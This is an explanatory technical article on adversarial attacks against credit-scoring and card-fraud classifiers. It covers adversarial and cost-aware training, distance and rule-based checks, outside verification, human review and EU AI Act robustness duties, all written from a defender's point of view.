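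A second dataset, from the lender Prosper, showed a much smaller effect for logistic regression. After FGSM training, the model's ROC AUC was 0.701 under FGSM and 0.695 without an attack, a difference well within the variation between splits. The retrained model may have learned to put little weight on the editable features, which would be a real defence, or the positive and negative effects of the shift may have cancelled out. The study doesn't report the weights, which would show which explanation is correct.

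#### The cost without an attack

On unaltered Lending Club data, FGSM training raised accuracy from 0.823 to 0.831 but lowered recall of defaults from 0.758 to 0.710, because the model flagged fewer loans. ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, fell only from 0.904 to 0.898.

Even the fall in recall is uncertain. FGSM and PGD produce the same altered records for a linear model, so training on either should give nearly the same classifier. Yet recall without an attack was 0.710 after FGSM training and 0.745 after PGD training, with the same ROC AUC. Most of that gap must come from randomness in training, which seems to have moved the cut-off. In another set of runs, recall was 0.728 after FGSM training and 0.735 after PGD training.

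Training on the exact worst-case loss avoids outdated attacks because the penalty depends on the current weights. If training reverses the sign of a weight, the assumed attack on that feature also reverses direction.

### Training against attackers who have to pay

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measure an attack by its cost to the attacker in dollars instead of by a norm. Their "cost-bounded" attacker can spend up to a fixed amount on each record. Their "utility-bounded" attacker can spend more on records that are worth more, as long as the gain minus the cost is at least a required profit, τ.

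One of their datasets has about 600,000 online payments, some of them fraudulent. They assume that a fraudster can change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for $20, roughly the price of a stolen card. The fraudster gains the value of the payment. A utility-bounded fraudster would therefore never buy a new card to get a $15 payment through, but might do so for a $500 payment.

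To train quickly, they run PGD on a simplified version of the problem. Each category becomes a column of zeros and ones, the attack may use fractions, and the cost becomes a weighted L1 norm. The simplified budget allows every change the attacker can afford, but also many impossible ones. As written, it doesn't limit an attack to one switch per feature, so at $0.10 a switch, $10 would allow the equivalent of 100 changes of device type.

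#### What the training achieved

Kireev and colleagues compare their defence with a much simpler one, which removes every feature the attacker can change. The attacker then has nothing to work with, and the only cost is accuracy:

| Data | All features | Editable features removed | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Online payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
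| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Adversarial training was not tested on the Twitter data because removing the editable features reduced accuracy so little. On the other two datasets, cost-bounded training worked when the budget assumed in training was right, and attackers made a profit only if they spent more than that budget. On the payment data, training for a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that removing the editable features was the better option. An attacker can make all three changes for $20.30, so a model trained for a $30 budget can't rely on any of those features.

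Utility-bounded training did better when the defender didn't know the attacker's aim. On the home loan data, training against attackers who demanded a profit of $1 million cut their success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy. Some cost-bounded models on the same data increased the attacker's profit because they protected small and large loans equally.

These defence results evidently come from TabNet, a neural network, since the method needs gradients and the logistic regression was only 62% accurate on the payments. The attack success rate was at least 50 percentage points lower against the logistic regression than against TabNet, but a less accurate model has fewer correct decisions for an attacker to overturn.

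For a linear classifier with numerical features, the approach has an exact form. If changing feature i by one unit costs cᵢ, an attacker with budget B can lower the score by at most B times the largest value of |wᵢ|/cᵢ. Training on this worst case limits the weights on features more tightly when they are cheaper to change. For a utility-bounded attacker, B is the payment's value minus τ, or zero if that is negative, so it varies by record, but the loss remains convex.

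Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that the defender has to estimate the attacker's costs and gains. A lower bound on the costs is enough for safety, but if the bound is too low, the model is trained to resist attacks that nobody could afford, which lowers its accuracy.

### Passing changes through to engineered features

Melo and colleagues, at the fraud detection company Feedzai, trained a fraud detector against the attack described earlier, which starts from a payment's raw fields. They had about 180 million card transactions but trained only on the 34 million online payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. Their model was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and it used about 250 engineered features.

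Fraud experts helped to set a cost for each change, on a scale where making every change costs 100:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number with the same card details | 33 |
| Entirely different card | 49 |

Some features can be updated exactly. If a card's spending in the past hour is 1,200 and the fraudster cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the new total is 1,150. Updating features is harder when the time of a payment changes, because different transactions then fall within each time window. For busy merchants, the system looks up the typical value at the new time. For cards with few transactions, a separate model estimates the new value. Melo and colleagues dropped the features that these models estimated badly, with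 no significant loss of performance.

Training then proceeds in rounds. In each round, the system picks 5% of the frauds in the training data, searches for the change within the cost limit that most reduces each one's fraud score, and continues training with the altered frauds in place of the originals. It then attacks a separate validation set using the updated model. Training stops when performance under attack no longer improves.

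Every round uses new attacks, so the model can't succeed just by recognising old ones. Melo and colleagues state that a model can't perform better under attack than without it, because their search never makes a fraud easier to detect, but the Lending Club results contradict this.

The performance measure was the area under the ROC curve up to a false alarm rate of 1%, because a bank can investigate only a small share of payments. Without adversarial training, this measure fell by about 30% under moderate attacks, and the strongest attacks made the model no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but lowered performance on unaltered payments by between 4% and 7%, with the largest drop in models trained on the strongest attacks.

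Training on stronger attacks didn't always help. A model trained with a cost limit of 30, which rules out attacks that need a new card, resisted small attacks better than models trained with higher limits. Raising the limit from 65 to 82 made little difference, because both limits allow the same kinds of change. Before choosing a limit, a bank therefore has to decide whether fraudsters can easily get new cards.

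The same idea needs less searching with a linear classifier, which Melo and colleagues didn't test. The developer can run each permitted change to a fraud through the bank's own processing and list the resulting feature values. The version with the lowest score is the worst case, and the developer trains on its loss, choosing the version again whenever the weights change. This loss is still convex in the weights, even if the changes include a new card or the features include ratios. If the updated features are accurate, every record used in training corresponds to a payment that a fraudster could make.

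## Which checks outside the classifier can catch an altered record?

An attacker evades a linear classifier by lowering one number, the score. A check outside the classifier examines something else about the record, so the attacker has to get past that too. A check on the model's confidence doesn't count as an outside check, because in logistic regression the probability depends only on the score, so sending low-confidence approvals to a reviewer amounts to lowering the cut-off.

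### Distance from ordinary payments

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a record is, given how the columns vary together. For a record x, column means μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

which is the L2 distance from the mean after whitening. In the earlier example with two standardised fields, the amount and the cardholder's usual spending have a correlation of 0.8. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the payment's distance is 1.6. If the amount is 1.5 above and the usual spending 1.5 below, the distance is 4.7, although neither field is more extreme than before.

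The components V1 to V28 in the Kaggle card data are uncorrelated and have means of zero, so the formula simplifies to

D² = (V1/σ₁)² + (V2/σ₂)² + … + (V28/σ₂₈)².

Fok and colleagues used a step of 2.2 in all 28 columns. When each column is divided by its standard deviation, as listed in the notebook *a02 fraud statistics*, this step has a squared length of 245, of which V28 contributes 44 and V1 only 1.3. Its length is 15.6. The average squared distance of a payment from the centre is 28, one for each column, so the root-mean-square distance is 5.3. The step is therefore about three times as long as a typical payment's distance from the centre.

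### Frauds are unusual before anyone alters them

A check that flags distant records may be detecting fraud in general rather than the attack. Another notebook, *IUM 2* (2024), summarises a sample of all 492 frauds and 492 random genuine payments. If the genuine half varies as much as the whole table, the frauds have a root-mean-square distance of about 26, much larger than the attack's step.

An attack on a linear classifier moves every fraud by the same step, so its effect on the frauds' average squared distance depends only on the signs of the 28 changes. The ranges below cover every combination of signs.

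| | Average squared distance, V1–V28 | Part from V25–V28 |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 28 | 4 |
| Unaltered frauds | about 670 | about 19 |
| Frauds after a step of 2.2 | about 640–1,190 | about 120–140 |

Altered frauds may look no more unusual than unaltered ones across all 28 columns. The last four columns separate them much better, because frauds are normally only slightly unusual there. For example, in the payment that Fok and colleagues print, V17's contribution to the squared distance fell from 71 to 34 after the attack, while V28's rose from 0.2 to 51.

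An evaluator therefore has to compare altered frauds with genuine payments, to measure false alarms, and with unaltered frauds, to see whether the check responds to the alteration.

A bank should set the cut-off for D², the squared distance, from the distances of its own genuine payments. If the columns were normally distributed, D² would follow a chi-square distribution and exceed 41.3 for only 5% of payments. But V28 has an excess kurtosis of 933, compared with 0 for a normal distribution, so its extreme values are much further from the mean. The largest is 103 standard deviations above the mean and adds more than 10,000 to one payment's D².

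Even a cut-off that flags only 1% of legitimate transactions would produce about 1,400 false alarms a day in the two-day table published by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, which averages 246 frauds a day. In Fok and colleagues' test, the same cut-off could add as many as 569 false alarms to the classifier's 454, and would recover at most the 36 frauds that the attack had hidden.

### Attacks that stay close to the data

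FGSM is easy to catch partly because it changes every record by the maximum amount allowed. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks on 11 tabular datasets and four models, including logistic regression. On the COMPAS criminal justice data, every record altered by FGSM or PGD was an outlier by Mahalanobis distance. The rate was 22–51%, depending on the model, for DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary. It was 6–9% for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which also looks for a small change.

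An attack can also have a low outlier rate because it failed. On two datasets, the Carlini and Wagner attack changed essentially no features when it targeted logistic regression. One was jm1, a table of software defects, where the attack's outlier rate was at least 16% on every model. That suggests at least 16% of unaltered jm1 records count as outliers, so a check with this cut-off would raise many false alarms.

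Against a linear classifier, an attacker who can set every column doesn't need to search for an inconspicuous change. If σₛ is the standard deviation of the score across all records, the shortest change in Mahalanobis distance that brings a score s down to the threshold t is

δ = −((s − t)/σₛ²) Σw, with length (s − t)/σₛ.

If the columns are uncorrelated, the attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight times its variance, so a low-variance column such as V28 barely moves. Suppose a fraud scores 3, the threshold is 0, and scores across all payments have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2. The attack must lower the score by 3, or 1.5 standard deviations, so its length is only 1.5.

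The attack also makes the fraud look more ordinary. A record's squared distance from the centre of the data is the sum of a part that affects the score and a part that doesn't. The first part is the squared number of standard deviations between the record's score and the average score. In the example, the attack reduces this part from (8/2)² = 16 to (5/2)² = 6.25 and leaves the second unchanged. As long as the threshold is above the average score, the attack brings any flagged fraud closer to the centre.

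An altered fraud record may still look unusual in ways that don't affect the classifier's score. But an attacker with complete control of the columns could remove those oddities or copy a genuine payment's row. A distance check is therefore useful only if the attacker can't freely choose the column values, which depends on which of the original fields they control.

Experiments on images also show that a distance check can fail when attackers account for it. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied the reverse of evasion, changing images so much that people could not recognise them but a neural network still gave them their original labels. A Mahalanobis distance check on the network's internal features flagged all the altered images, while checks based on the network's confidence flagged none. An attack adapted to the Mahalanobis check evaded it too, with no drop in success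 rate.

#### An on-manifold attack for tables

Most tables don't follow a normal distribution, so a small Mahalanobis distance doesn't guarantee a realistic record. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, on each dataset. Its encoder compresses a record into 8 or 16 numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers back into a record. The attack adjusts the compressed numbers until the classifier mislabels the decoded record, while keeping the adjustment small. Because the decoder has learned which values occur together, changing one compressed number can change several columns consistently.

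They tested an ordinary neural network, a soft decision tree and a TabTransformer, but no linear classifier. The results for the ordinary neural network were:

| Data | PGD: success | PGD: outliers | On-manifold: success | On-manifold: outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 95.8% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Phishing websites | 96.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 17.8% |
| German credit | 89.5% | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0% |
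| Electricity prices | 62.6% | 0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Pen-written digits | 85.4% | 0.5% | 90.8% | 5.5% |
| Forest cover | 95.0% | 100% | 88.7% | 36.1% |

The gain was largest on the phishing data, where the share of attacks that both succeeded and stayed within the distribution rose from 0% to 80.6%. On the German credit data, the new attack reached only 9.4%, compared with 70.4% for PGD. That table has only 1,000 records, too few to train the autoencoder well, and the decoder restored only 74% of the categorical values correctly. A fraudster with little data would also struggle to train the autoencoder.

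The outlier rates may be too low for all the attacks. He et al. print a test that compares the distance, instead of its square, with the chi-square cut-off. For records compressed to 16 numbers, this test would flag only those at a distance above 26.3, when the correct limit is 5.1. They also measure distance in the attacker's compressed space, where the attack keeps its changes small. A bank that checks the decoded records might catch more of the altered ones.

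### Rules between fields

Two values in a record can each be ordinary but contradict each other. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. A rule that rejects this combination can catch an altered record no matter how small the change is.

The number of false alarms depends on where the rule comes from. A rule that follows from arithmetic, such as the requirement that a loan's instalment match its amount, rate and term, fails on a genuine record only when the data contain an error or the lender has rounded a value. Rules mined from data are less reliable. The rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues mined from the bank marketing data would flag about 117 of every 1,000 genuine customers if a bank used them as an alarm.

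Attackers can also build the rules into the attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues' attack, using an older kind of mined rule, both fooled neural networks and satisfied the rules on 87.6% of records, compared with at most 60.0% in earlier work. The earlier researchers had taken their low success rates as evidence that such rules make models more robust. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* lets an attacker give some rules more weight than others, which would help if a bank enforced only some of them strictly.

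Besides discovering existing rules, a defender can add new ones. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) found that adding engineered constraints between features protected models as effectively as adversarial retraining.

In payment fraud, however, the bank usually calculates the linked columns itself. If a fraudster lowers the amount, the bank's software updates the card's average, so the two still agree. Rules that check whether calculated columns agree therefore catch someone who edits rows inside the bank's systems, or a researcher's unrealistic attack, but not a fraudster who makes a different payment. These rules are more useful in credit scoring, where applicants supply some of the linked values.

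### Checking values against outside records

An applicant can keep a false form consistent by changing several answers together. In the Lending Club data, the median income is $64,000 and the median debt-to-income ratio is 16.9%. An applicant with both values pays about $900 a month towards debts. If they claim to earn $90,000, they also have to report a ratio of 12.0% to keep the monthly payments the same. The form then passes a consistency check, but a tax record or payslip would still show the real income.

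An applicant who knows that the lender will check a tax record still has to change that record or forge a document to pass the check. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for neural networks on tabular data, states that only defences based on adversarial training are reliable, and that all others fail against attackers who know about them. That claim is too broad if it is applied to outside verification.

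An attacker can't change a verified value, so that feature's weight no longer helps them. The loan experiments in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* give some idea of how much this matters. When FGSM and PGD could alter only the fields that applicants might misreport, they reduced logistic regression's ROC AUC from 0.904 to 0.862. With the same budget and no restrictions on which fields they could alter, FGSM reduced ROC AUC to 0.78 and PGD to 0.74, though the paper doesn't specify the model used for that test. The restricted attack could alter any applicant's income, even if the lender had verified it, so the result may overstate the remaining risk.

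Verification produces false alarms when honest applicants have changed jobs, work for themselves or appear in outdated records. If 3% of 1,000 honest applicants fail an income check for these reasons, the lender has to investigate 30 of them.

For a card payment, the bank can ask the cardholder to approve the purchase in an app. If the bank asks, a fraudster who has only the card details fails, however low the score is. A false alarm also costs less when the bank asks than when it blocks the payment, so the bank can use a lower cut-off. If asking costs a tenth as much as blocking, Dal Pozzolo's cost formula lowers the 1% cut-off in the earlier example to about 0.1%. The attacker then has to lower the score by a further 2.3 to avoid the request.

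This check fails if the fraudster also controls the cardholder's phone or persuades the cardholder to approve the payment.

### Human review and second models

Reviewers can notice things that aren't in the table, such as a forged payslip or an implausible explanation. They need the original fields to do this, since nobody can judge whether a V14 of −1.26 makes sense. They usually see only the cases the system flags, so they can't catch a payment that has already evaded it.

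Random review can catch some altered records, but it is inefficient. After Fok and colleagues' attack, 44 frauds remained among about 56,450 payments that the classifier had passed, so a random sample of 1,000 of those payments would contain 0.8 frauds on average. Random review is better suited to estimating how many frauds the classifier misses over several months, which could reveal an attack that barely changes the number of alerts.

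Attackers can also try to make a change less noticeable to reviewers. LowProFool, an attack described in *TabAttackBench*, penalises changes to a feature more heavily the higher its importance vᵢ, which is its absolute correlation with the label. With an L2 penalty, the best such attack on a linear classifier changes each feature in proportion to wᵢ/vᵢ², where wᵢ is the feature's weight. It therefore favours columns that correlate weakly with the label but still have some weight in the classifier. A reviewer who examines only the most important fields could miss the change.

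A second model can catch an altered record if the change that fooled the first model doesn't also fool the second. Adding the random forest from Fok and colleagues' test would have raised recall under attack only from 0.56 to 0.58, whereas Carminati and colleagues' forest caught most of the records that had fooled their neural network. A second model that uses different information, such as data about the device, should be harder to fool with the same change.

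If the bank acts when either model flags a record, it can get as many false alarms as the two models produce combined. Acting only when both flag it reduces false alarms, but an attacker then has to evade only one model.

### The EU AI Act

Under Annex III of the EU AI Act, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score are high-risk, unless they are used to detect financial fraud. The entry covers natural persons, so a model that scores only companies falls outside it.

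Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't set a perturbation budget or minimum detection rate, or require any of the checks above.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027, so lenders should check the consolidated text for the date that applies.
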